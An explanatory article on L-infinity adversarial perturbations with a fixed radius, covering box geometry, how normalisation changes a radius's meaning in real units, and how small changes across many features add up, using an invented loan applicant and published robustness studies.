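# L-infinity adversarial perturbations with a fixed radius: what the limit allows and what it leaves open

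## What an L-infinity limit says

An L-infinity adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that moves no single number by more than a fixed amount, called the radius and written ε (epsilon). Researchers developed the idea mostly on images, where the numbers are pixel intensities, and later applied it to loan records, network traffic and other tables of data. A typical specification is "radius 0.1 over normalised features". Normalising rescales the features to comparable ranges, usually either to the interval from 0 to 1 (min-max scaling) or to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (standardisation).

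### Classifiers, attacks and threat models

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a finite set of classes, such as spam or not spam, or approve or refuse. It receives each input as a list of numbers, the feature vector x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), in which each number is one feature. A colour pixel therefore counts as three features, one per colour channel, and a loan application might have features such as income and existing debt.

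An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model without changing the model. An altered input that succeeds is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. It dates the earliest evasion attacks to 1988 and describes attacks on spam filters from 2004, so the problem is older than modern neural networks. In lending, for example, *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes an adversary who wants to change the model's answer on any application to "approved".

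Judging such an attack, or a defence against it, requires a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The loan applicant wants to turn a refusal into an approval. The applicant might have complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters (a white-box attack), or might only be able to send queries and read the answers (a black-box attack). An L-infinity limit specifies only part of what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers often also assume, without saying so, that the attacker can directly change the model's input features. That is fairly plausible for an image file, but less so for a loan applicant, who fills in forms and sends payslips that somebody else's software turns into features.

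### The box

Write the perturbation as d = (d₁, d₂, …, dₙ), so that the changed input is x' = x + d. The L-infinity norm of d is the size of its largest single entry, ignoring sign:

‖d‖∞ = max(|d₁|, |d₂|, …, |dₙ|)

The norm ‖d‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of d, so the limit ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε allows exactly those inputs x' for which |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

Mathematicians call this set a ball because it contains every point within a given distance of a centre, but it is shaped like a box. With one feature, it is an interval from x − ε to x + ε. With two, each feature has its own interval, and the set is a square. For example, a radius of 0.1 around the point (0.5, 0.3) lets the first feature range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.2 to 0.4, in any combination. With three features, the set is a cube with sides of length 2ε, and the same construction works in any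 number of dimensions. At each corner of the box, every feature has moved by the full radius, up or down. A square has four corners, a cube has eight, and a box in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰, a little over a billion.

Three other measures of size are often used alongside the L-infinity norm. The L0 norm counts the features that have changed, though *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) notes that it is not technically a norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the perturbation (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.05), these three measures are 3, 0.25 and 0.15 respectively, and the L-infinity norm is 0.1.

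An L-infinity limit caps the change to each feature but not the number of features changed, so an attacker may change all of them at once. For images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a limit on the change to each pixel, "with no limit on the number of pixels that are modified". Each feature may go up or down, regardless of what happens to the others. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.1, an applicant who moves income by 0.1 may still move debt by up to 0.1 in either direction, whereas an L2 limit of 0.1 would leave no room to change debt. Unused allowance does not carry over, so an attacker who leaves 29 of 30 features untouched still may not move the thirtieth by 0.11.

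Real attackers may not have this much freedom. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, tried radii from 0 to 0.3 on standardised features of web addresses and network traffic. They acknowledge that "not all features may be independently manipulable in practice" and defend the limit as an upper bound on what an attacker could do. That seems fair, provided the attacker cannot move any feature further than the radius.

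The rule sets no separate limit on the total change either. With 30 features and a radius of 0.1, the absolute changes can add up to 3.0. A researcher who wants a lower total has to cap it separately, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does for images. That paper limits both the total absolute change and the change to any one coordinate, and it requires the altered values to stay between 0 and 1. Only the limit on each coordinate is an L-infinity limit. The 0-to-1 requirement is so common in work on images that readers can easily mistake it for part of the norm.

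An L-infinity limit also doesn't account for a feature's importance or the plausibility of the altered input. A change of 0.1 counts the same whether the feature decides most applications or has no effect on the model's output. The limit doesn't require the number of dependants to remain a whole number, the debt-to-income ratio to match the debt and the income, or the altered applicant to still deserve the same decision. The case for using such norms anyway is modest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that none of the norms it discusses models human perception perfectly, but that each gives a mathematically explicit threat model.

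### The argument from measurement precision

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the first argument for capping the largest change, rather than the number of changes or their sum, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store each intensity in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, so anything finer than 1/255 of the range is lost. If every entry of a perturbation is smaller than that, the file could not have recorded the difference between the original and the altered image, so a classifier should give both the same answer. Strictly, rounding is sure to remove a change to a stored value only if the change is under half a step, but the argument still holds with this correction. It also requires the classes to be well separated, as Goodfellow and colleagues state.

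This explains the choice of norm rather well. Storage rounds each number separately, so the test is whether each change is smaller than the rounding step. The number of changed features and the sum of the changes don't matter.

However, the argument covers only very small radii. The paper's best-known demonstration uses a radius of 0.007, which corresponds to the lowest-order bit of an 8-bit image on the input scale of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Carlini and Wagner later made another classifier, Inception v3, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. A change of one whole bit survives storage, so it falls just outside the argument, though no viewer could see it.

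Other experiments in the 2014 paper used much larger radii. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.25, or about 64 steps of 1/255. They justified this choice differently, arguing that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with values anywhere in a band of width 0.5, and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used 0.1. A footnote to that result gives the standard deviation of the data, roughly 0.5, but doesn't explain the choice of radius.

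A radius of 0.1 is usually too large to justify by the precision of the data. On intensities from 0 to 1, it spans about 25 steps of an 8-bit image. Under min-max scaling, it is a tenth of a feature's whole range, and a lender knows an applicant's income far more precisely than that. The precision argument does work for a yes-or-no feature stored as 0 or 1, because rounding to 0 or 1 removes a change of 0.1. For most numerical features, whoever sets the radius needs another justification, perhaps that a reviewer would not notice the change or that the right decision stays the same. Published work often offers neither. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, write that, as far as they know, researchers have picked the perturbation size for each dataset arbitrarily.

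### Why researchers fix the radius

The number is often arbitrary, but researchers fix one partly because the problem is meaningless without a limit. An attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, which should change a classifier's answer. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, this is why the field limited changes to a norm ball around each image, as a stand-in for "still looks the same". Researchers could then apply a single number, such as 8/255 per pixel, to every image and model and compare methods on equal terms.

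Fixing the number in advance also makes claims testable. If a developer claims that a model withstands every change up to 0.1 on a given input, one misclassified point within that limit refutes the claim, but a misclassified point at 0.11 does not. Carlini and colleagues hold that without a threat model, a proposed defence is usually either impossible or trivial to falsify, and that this applies even to research with no security motive. They also expect critics to attack a defence within its stated threat model. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with L-infinity changes below 0.1 is useful to the field but does not count as breaking the defence.

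A precise limit makes a precise promise possible too. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let S stand for the set of allowed perturbations and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. They then take the average, over inputs x with true labels y, of

max over d in S of L(x + d, y)

and train the model to make this average small. If the worst loss in the box around an input is small enough, no permitted change fools the model there, whatever method the attacker uses. A defence built against one particular attack gives no such assurance.

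Most evaluations report a simpler figure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within the stated limit. Ideally this figure would cover every permitted perturbation. In practice an evaluator runs a particular attack, which may miss a perturbation that causes an error, so the measured figure can be too high but not too low. Definitions also vary. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count predictions that remain correct, while Gerlach and colleagues count inputs on which the prediction does not change. Taken literally, the second definition would give a score of 100% to a model that approves everybody. Gerlach and colleagues presumably mean correct predictions, since they divide the figure by ordinary accuracy.

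*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) doubts that the L-infinity limit matches real security problems. It reports that Goodfellow and colleagues intended the limit as a toy problem on which evaluation would be easy. The toy problem has turned out to be hard, and Rando and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "largely unsolved".

### Fixed radius or smallest successful change

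There is another way to pose the problem, and for neural networks it came first. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set no radius. They looked for the smallest perturbation r, by the L2 norm, that made the classifier f give a chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1

The outcome is a distance, the average distortion needed to reduce a model's accuracy to zero. For six models trained on handwritten digits, it ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 per pixel (as a root-mean-square change on a 0-to-1 scale). The model that needed the most distortion was also the least accurate on unaltered digits.

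*AttackBench* (2024) calls an attack fixed-budget if it makes the model's answer as wrong as possible within a given size of change, and minimum-norm if it looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The minimum-norm problem is harder, partly because "the answer is wrong" is a yes-or-no condition with no slope for a gradient method to follow. Gerlach and colleagues make a similar point about exact methods for decision trees. With a fixed radius, these methods only have to decide whether the box contains a misclassified point, which can be much easier than finding the nearest one.

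Finding the smallest successful change to each input gives more information than testing at one radius. An input withstands a radius of ε exactly when its smallest successful change is larger than ε, so Scionis and colleagues use minimum-norm attacks to draw robust accuracy as a curve over all radii. Suppose a model classifies five test inputs correctly, and the smallest L-infinity changes that defeat it are 0.02, 0.06, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.30. Its robust accuracy on those five is 80% at a radius of 0.05 and 40% at 0.1. Testing only at 0.1 would give the 40% figure but not the 80%. The average smallest change, another common summary of robustness, is 0.124, even though an attacker with a radius of 0.1 defeats the model on three of the five inputs.

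## Converting a radius of 0.1 into real units

To convert a radius of 0.1 into real units, you need to know how the features were normalised. Depending on the normalisation, the same radius can mean a change of six years or a little over one year in a loan applicant's age, and 25 or about six grey levels in an image. The arithmetic is easy because it only reverses the normalisation.

### The formulas

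Min-max scaling replaces a value x with (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are usually the feature's smallest and largest values in the training data. Multiplying by the range undoes the division, so in the feature's own units the radius is

ε × (max − min)

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) scale the limit by each feature's range in *CaFA*, a system for attacking models of tabular data. If feature i has range Rᵢ, it may take any value from xᵢ − εRᵢ to xᵢ + εRᵢ. They set ε to 1/30, so a feature can move by up to a thirtieth of its range in either direction. They also run an ordinary attack, without this scaling, at ε = 100. That ε is 3,000 times larger, but the ratio doesn't show which attacker has more freedom because only the first ε is multiplied by the feature's range.

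Standardisation replaces x with (x − mean) / SD, where SD is the standard deviation, so the radius in real units is

ε × SD

The mean doesn't affect the conversion, because subtracting the same number from two values leaves their difference unchanged. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), Rajhans and Khawarey express their largest radius, 0.3, as 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

A lender might also take the logarithm of a skewed feature such as income before scaling it. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so the limit becomes a factor rather than an amount:

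x may be multiplied or divided by up to e^(εs)

Here s is the standard deviation of the logged feature, or its range under min-max scaling. Suppose the natural logarithm of income has a standard deviation of 0.8. A radius of 0.1 then allows income to be multiplied or divided by up to e^0.08, or about 1.083. Someone who earns 30,000 could report anything from about 27,700 to 32,500, and someone who earns 300,000 could report about 277,000 to 325,000.

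### A loan applicant's box

The lender, the applicant and all the figures in this example are invented. The lender's model uses five features, none of them log-transformed. The applicant is 30, earns 30,000 a year, has 6 open accounts out of 8 in total, and has no mortgage.

| Feature | Applicant | Range in the data | SD | Box at 0.1, min-max | Box at 0.1, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
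| Age | 30 | 18 to 78 | 12 | 24 to 36 | 28.8 to 31.2 |
| Income | 30,000 | 0 to 500,000 | 40,000 | 0 to 80,000 | 26,000 to 34,000 |
| Open accounts | 6 | 0 to 30 | 4 | 3 to 9 | 5.6 to 6.4 |
| Accounts in total | 8 | 0 to 40 | 6 | 4 to 12 | 7.4 to 8.6 |
| Mortgage (0 = no, 1 = yes) | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.05 |

Min-max scaling allows a change of 6 years, 50,000 of income, 3 open accounts and 4 total accounts, in either direction. The applicant could therefore report an income of 80,000, well over double the true figure. Standardisation allows a change of 1.2 years and 4,000 of income, and the numbers of accounts cannot change if they have to stay whole. Most people would probably call only the standardised box small.

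No single standardised radius reproduces the min-max box. The range is 5 standard deviations wide for age, 12.5 for income, 7.5 for open accounts, about 6.7 for total accounts and 2 for the mortgage. Matching a min-max radius of 0.1 would take a standardised radius of 0.5 for age, 1.25 for income and 0.2 for the mortgage. Changing the scaling changes the shape of the box as well as its size, so a robust accuracy measured under one scaling can't be converted to the other, and the attack has to be run again.

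Published radii for tabular data look quite different in real units. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such data, uses a radius of 0.3 for three of its attacks. On the invented lender's data, 0.3 would be 18 years of age and 150,000 of income under min-max scaling, or 3.6 years and 12,000 under standardisation. Ben-Tov and colleagues use 1/30 with min-max ranges, which would be 2 years, about 16,700 of income and one account of either sort.

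The min-max limit on income would run from −20,000 to 80,000, but the table starts it at zero because a negative income makes no sense here. On a 0-to-1 scale, *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) gives what remains of each feature's interval after such a cut as

max(x − ε, 0) to min(x + ε, 1)

Inputs near an edge therefore have smaller boxes. Clipping removes a fifth of this applicant's interval for income and half of the interval for the mortgage, which leaves 40% of the box's volume. An input at the edge on all n features keeps only 1/2ⁿ of the volume. Volume can exaggerate the loss, though. An applicant who wants a loan has little reason to report a lower income, so clipping income at zero probably doesn't limit this attacker.

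Standardised data have no natural edges at 0 and 1, so the limits on valid values have to come from the original units. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacks a credit-default model with a radius of 0.05 on standardised features. The study describes keeping each feature within a valid range, such as non-negative amounts and credit utilisation between 0 and 1. On the invented lender's data, 0.05 would be about seven months of age and 2,000 of income. In Baviskar's data, a one-step attack at that radius reduced the model's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. (The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter.)

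### How one outlier widens the box for everyone

If the lender adds one customer with an income of 5,000,000 to the training data, or a clerk types an extra zero after 500,000, the range grows tenfold and a min-max radius of 0.1 allows a change of 500,000. The applicant with an income of 30,000 may then report up to 530,000, although neither the applicant nor the specified radius has changed.

This affects standardisation less. If the lender has 10,000 other customers with a mean income of 50,000, the new customer raises the standard deviation from 40,000 to about 64,000, so the permitted change rises from 4,000 to 6,400.

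Real data can be worse. *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, by RV, Lemaitre and Unterthiner in the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, uses Californian housing data. Average occupancy is between 0 and 6 people per household in most blocks, but above 1,200 in a few. Min-max scaling therefore squeezes the ordinary values into the interval from 0 to 0.005. A radius of 0.1 is 20 times as wide as that interval and converts to at least 120 people per household.

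Standardisation doesn't fully solve the problem in this dataset. Most standardised values lie between −0.2 and 0.2 for occupancy, but between −2 and 4 for median income. The same radius of 0.1 therefore lets an attacker change occupancy by a quarter of its usual range, but income by only a sixtieth.

RV and colleagues also show scalings that resist outliers. Robust scaling divides by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so a radius of ε converts to ε times that distance. Most values of both housing features then lie between −2 and 3. A quantile transformation replaces each value with its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.1 then means ten percentile points, but their size in real units varies across the distribution. Ten points might be a few thousand in income near the middle, where values are close together, and hundreds of thousands at the top.

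The lender can also cap extreme values before scaling, as Baviskar's pipeline can do at the 1st and 99th percentiles. If a loan officer has to understand the limit, capping or robust scaling seems better than ranks, because each feature keeps a single conversion factor. The lender doesn't need to retrain the model for this, because the limit and the model can use different scales as long as someone converts between them correctly.

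### Yes-or-no features and categories

The mortgage feature has only two possible values for a real applicant. Under min-max scaling they are 1 apart, so an attacker with a radius of 0.1 cannot turn "no mortgage" into "mortgage". The box still contains values such as 0.07, which no applicant could have, but the model will accept them and may give a different answer as a result. Ben-Tov and colleagues give an example from detecting phishing, where criminals imitate a trusted website. One feature records whether a page uses a "mailto" link, and an attack can set it to 0.5. It is unclear what page, if any, would produce that value.

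Standardisation makes the cost of a flip depend on how common the feature is. If a share p of applicants have a 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the distance between 0 and 1 in standardised units is

1 / √(p(1 − p))

That distance is 2 when half of all applicants have a mortgage, as the standard deviation of 0.5 in the table implies, and 2 is the minimum for any yes-or-no feature. It is about 3.3 for a feature that only 10% of applicants have, and about 10 for one that 1% have, perhaps a past bankruptcy. Rarity has no obvious connection with how easily an applicant could lie about a feature, so these differences in distance are only a result of the scaling. Raising the radius to 2 to let the mortgage feature flip would also let income move by 80,000, unless the lender sets a separate radius for each feature.

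Rajhans and Khawarey describe one of their datasets as 10,000 web addresses with 48 binary or ternary features. At their largest radius of 0.3, no binary feature can flip. A ternary feature with the values −1, 0 and 1 cannot reach its next value either, because that step is at least one standard deviation. Any change to these features within the limit therefore produces a value that no real web page has. They also mention features that take a wide range of values, and an attacker might be able to make real changes to those within the limit.

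Categorical features with more than two options are often one-hot encoded, which gives each option its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that switching from [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0] changes the input by a large, fixed L2 distance, while numerical features can move by much smaller amounts. The L-infinity norm has the same problem. If the columns haven't been rescaled, a switch has an L-infinity distance of exactly 1, so a radius of 0.1 rules it out but permits invalid encodings such as [0.1, 0.9, 0.1], whose entries don't add up to 1.

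*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, produced values of up to 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1 when it was run on a table without constraints. A radius of 0.1 would prevent values that large, but an attack would still have to remove fractions separately. Ben-Tov and colleagues apply their scaled limit only to features with a natural order. For other features, their attack switches whole categories.

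### Images and their scales

For an image with intensities from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels out of 255. That is more than three times 8/255, the bound that Fort (2025) calls standard in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*.

On simple images, a radius of 0.1 may reduce a classifier's accuracy only slightly. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a PyTorch tutorial, Inkawhich (2018) attacks a small classifier of handwritten digits. Its accuracy falls from 98.7% without an attack to 90.6% at a radius of 0.1 and 16.5% at 0.3. Inkawhich finds that the changes start to become evident at 0.15, but that people can still identify the digits at 0.3.

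These conversions assume a scale from 0 to 1, which not all models use. In *RoBIC*, a benchmark for image classifiers, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) note that some models take inputs from −1 to 1 or from −3 to 3. A radius of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels on the 0-to-1 scale, 12.75 on the −1-to-1 scale and 4.25 on the −3-to-3 scale. Maho and colleagues write that most papers measure the size of a change after converting images to the model's scale, which they call a mistake because it prevents a fair comparison. They measure changes on the original scale from 0 to 255 and round the altered images to whole numbers.

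The scale also matters for the one-bit radius of 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet. One grey level is 0.0039 on a 0-to-1 scale, so their figure implies an input scale about 1.8 units wide. A reader who assumed a 0-to-1 scale would think the attack could change each pixel by about 1.8 grey levels instead of one.

### Applying the radius after standardisation

Many image models standardise each colour channel before the first layer. *single attack pytorch resnet18*, an example script from the Foolbox attack library, uses standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for the three channels. An evaluator who means to allow a change of 0.1 on the pixel scale might mistakenly apply that limit to the standardised values. In the first channel, the real limit would then be 0.1 × 0.229, or about 5.8 grey levels instead of 25.5. The attack would have less than a quarter of its intended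 strength, and the model would look more robust than it is.

The correction is to divide the radius by each channel's standard deviation:

standardised radius for channel c = ε / SD of channel c

For a pixel radius of 0.1, this gives about 0.437, 0.446 and 0.444. The three numbers differ because the channels have different standard deviations, but all represent the same change in pixel values. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) uses this conversion to attack models that predict the gold price from chart images. Ma also divides the attack's step size by each channel's standard deviation and converts the valid pixel limits of 0 and 1 to (0 − mean) / SD and (1 − mean) / SD.

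Inkawhich's tutorial avoids the conversion by undoing the standardisation before adding the perturbation. The code then clips the result to the interval from 0 to 1 and standardises it again for the model. The digits have a standard deviation of 0.3081, so adding 0.1 to the standardised image would have changed the original pixel values by only 0.031. The model's accuracy in the tutorial is 98.7% at a radius of 0, 96.3% at 0.05 and 90.6% at 0.1, so making this mistake at 0.1 would presumably have given a figure between the first two.

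Attack libraries handle standardisation differently. In the report on the Torchattacks library, Kim (2020) tells users to scale all examples to between 0 and 1 and warns that the attacks do not reverse any normalisation. Users therefore have to build the standardisation into the model. Foolbox's script passes the means and standard deviations to a wrapper around the model and sets the bounds to 0 and 1, which keeps the radius in pixel units.

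Applying the radius after standardisation isn't necessarily a mistake for tabular data. All the pixels in an image share a meaningful original scale, but age and income do not, so they need some kind of scaling. Without it, a limit of 0.1 would mean 0.1 years for age and 0.1 units of currency for income. It is a mistake, however, to state the radius on one scale and apply it on another.

Even with the right scale, code can break the limit. Fort, who had co-designed a defence, examined an attack that seemed to have reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. Each round of the attack respected the limit of 8/255, but it started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Comparing the final image with the original would have exposed the error, which the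 attack's creators acknowledged. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, although this test used a stronger version of the defence.

### What to state with a radius

For a radius to mean anything, whoever reports it should state:

- which features the limit covers, and how the attack treats yes-or-no features and categories;
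- how they scaled each feature, including any logarithm or cap on extreme values before the scaling;
- the minimum and maximum, or the standard deviation, of each feature, and the data that these figures come from;
- the scale on which the radius applies, and any conversion to the scale that the model uses;
- the limits on valid values, in original units, and whether the attack rounds whole-number features before testing the model's answer;
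- the radius in real units for the features that matter most, such as "6 years of age and 50,000 of income";
- the largest change to each feature that the attack actually made, measured between the final input and the original.

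## How small changes to every feature add up

Changing one feature by 0.1 may barely affect a model's answer, but changing all of them by 0.1 can reverse it. Changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker has no reason to leave any useful feature alone.

### The worst case for a linear score

A linear model makes this easy to calculate. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant b:

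s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose the lender approves an application when the score s is above zero. A perturbation d changes the score by

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Each term contains only one feature's change, and each change has its own limit, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If wᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise feature i by ε. If wᵢ is negative, the best choice is to lower it by ε. Either way the score rises by ε|wᵢ|, and no permitted change to that feature can raise it further. Adding up the features gives

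largest shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The attacker reaches this maximum at the corner of the box that matches the signs of the weights. A feature with a weight of zero can take any permitted value. To lower the score instead, the attacker goes to the opposite corner. Meyer (2017) worked through this derivation in *Notes on Maximization of Inner Products over Norm Balls* after failing to see why Goodfellow and colleagues' sign rule gave the maximum.

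The smallest radius at which a linear model's answer can change is the absolute value of its score divided by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For a nonlinear model, using the score's slopes at the original input in place of the weights gives only an approximation, and an attacker usually has to search for the worst input.

### The loan applicant's score

Suppose the invented lender uses a linear model on min-max scaled features, with the weights below and a constant of −0.64. The applicant's scaled features are 0.2, 0.06, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which give a score of −0.4, so the lender refuses the application.

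| Feature | Weight | Original value | Value at the best corner | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8 | 30 | 36 | 0.08 |
| Income | 3.0 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 0.30 |
| Open accounts | −1.0 | 6 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Accounts in total | 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 0.05 |
| Mortgage | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| All five | | | | 0.60 |

The best corner, which changes all five features by the full radius, raises the score from −0.4 to 0.2, so the lender approves the loan. Income is the most useful feature, but changing it alone gains only 0.3 and leaves the score at −0.1. Changing only the other four also gains 0.3. So the applicant has to change income and some of the less useful features.

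If the applicant changed every feature, a radius just above 0.4/6, or about 0.067, would be enough to reverse the decision. Changing income alone would require a radius of about 0.133 and a reported income of nearly 97,000.

The outcome depends on how the features are scaled. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation and dividing by its range rewrites the model for standardised features without changing its decision on any application. The weights become 0.16, 0.24, −0.13, 0.075 and 0.35. Their absolute values add up to about 0.96, so a radius of 0.1 shifts the score by less than 0.1 and the refusal stands. The mortgage feature, which had the second-smallest weight under min-max scaling, now has the largest. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) makes the same point in general, that rescaling changes the damage from an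 attack of a fixed size even though the predictions stay the same.

### Growth with the number of features

If every weight in a model is 0.05 in size, a radius of 0.1 allows each feature to shift the score by up to 0.005. With 100 features, the worst shift is 0.5. With 10,000, it is 50, although the attacker still cannot move any feature by more than 0.1.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument in 2014 to explain why adversarial examples exist. They pointed out that a linear model with enough inputs has the same weakness as a neural network, so the explanation does not require the extreme nonlinearity that others had blamed. They demonstrated this with logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability, so the sign rule finds the worst corner exactly. Their model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in 784-pixel images with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99%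 at a radius of 0.25. People could not readily tell that the perturbation had anything to do with 3s and 7s. The result is mainly of historical interest, because the model was very simple and undefended, and the radius was two and a half times as large as 0.1.

The worst shift grows from 0.5 to 50 only if the weights stay the same size as features are added, and they usually don't. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the 2014 argument on this point. Developers normally start training a neural network with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, to keep signals at a stable strength from layer to layer. The worst shift then grows with √n instead of n. In the example above, going from 100 to 10,000 features would shrink the weights from 0.05 to 0.005, and the worst shift would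 rise from 0.5 to 5.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √n rule holds for most common network designs before training. In their experiments it still held after ordinary training and after training on attacked inputs, but it weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised steep slopes more heavily.

Extra features can make a model both more accurate and more vulnerable to attack. In an example from Ribeiro and Schön, a model estimates a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 from n noisy measurements, giving each a weight of 1/√n. The mean squared error is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows. But the weights add up to √n, so a perturbation of radius 0.1 can shift the prediction by 1 with 100 measurements and by 10 with 10,000.

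That growth comes from the scaling in this example, where individual features get smaller as their number increases, so a fixed radius becomes larger relative to each of them. With n standardised features, each weight would be about 1.4/n, and the worst shift would be about 0.14 whatever the value of n. A lender with a linear model should therefore add up the absolute weights, in the units in which the radius applies, before concluding that a long list of features is dangerous.

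There is direct evidence that trained image classifiers are easier to attack when their inputs are larger. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to several sizes and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. They measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 on pictures of food and more than 20 on AI-generated pictures.

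Those factors are for squared changes. The typical change per pixel falls roughly 2.4-fold to 4.8-fold. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so under the √n rule alone, the reduction would be about 6.2-fold. The attacks minimised L2 distance, so the figures don't carry over directly to an L-infinity limit. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

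### Optimised changes and random noise

The changes add up only because the attacker chooses their directions. If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by ε, the average shift in a linear score is zero, and the standard deviation is

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

In a linear model with weights of magnitude 0.05 and a radius of 0.1, random noise that raises or lowers each feature by the full radius typically shifts the output by 0.05 with 100 features and by 0.5 with 10,000. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change can shift the output by 0.5 with 100 features, 10 times as much as the noise, and by 50 with 10,000, 100 times as much. With 100 features, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ corners of the allowed region produces the full shift in a given direction, so random noise will practically never produce it.

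*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a similar result for L2 distance, showing that linear classifiers withstand random noise about √n times larger than the worst-case changes they withstand. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends this to other norms. For noise inside an L-infinity box, the factor is roughly the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is close to √n when many weights have similar sizes and 1 when the model uses a single feature.

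The loan model has few features, and income dominates, so the factor is only about 1.8. If the applicant randomly moved each feature up or down by the full radius, ignoring the limits at zero, four of the 32 possible combinations would lead to approval. The applicant could therefore reach one of those four by luck, though someone who saw it might assume the applicant had studied the model.

For the same reason, training a model on random noise does little to protect it against attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network on handwritten digits after randomly adding or subtracting the full radius at each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits at a radius of 0.25, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%, although they also used a larger network for that experiment.

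An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often random noise would have succeeded. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, made this comparison on two network-traffic datasets with 75 and 114 standardised features. They tested XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which are pretrained and classify new rows using labelled examples supplied at prediction time. For each row that a model had classified correctly, they tried an optimised perturbation and then random noise, drawing each feature's change uniformly from −ε to ε.

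The optimised attack usually did much better than noise. On N-BaIoT, which has 114 features, its success rate against XGBoost was 52 percentage points higher than that of noise at a radius of 0.1. At 0.5, the attack succeeded on 64.7% of rows and noise on 26.1%. The largest gap for TabPFN-2.5 on the same data was 54.3 points, at a radius of 0.3.

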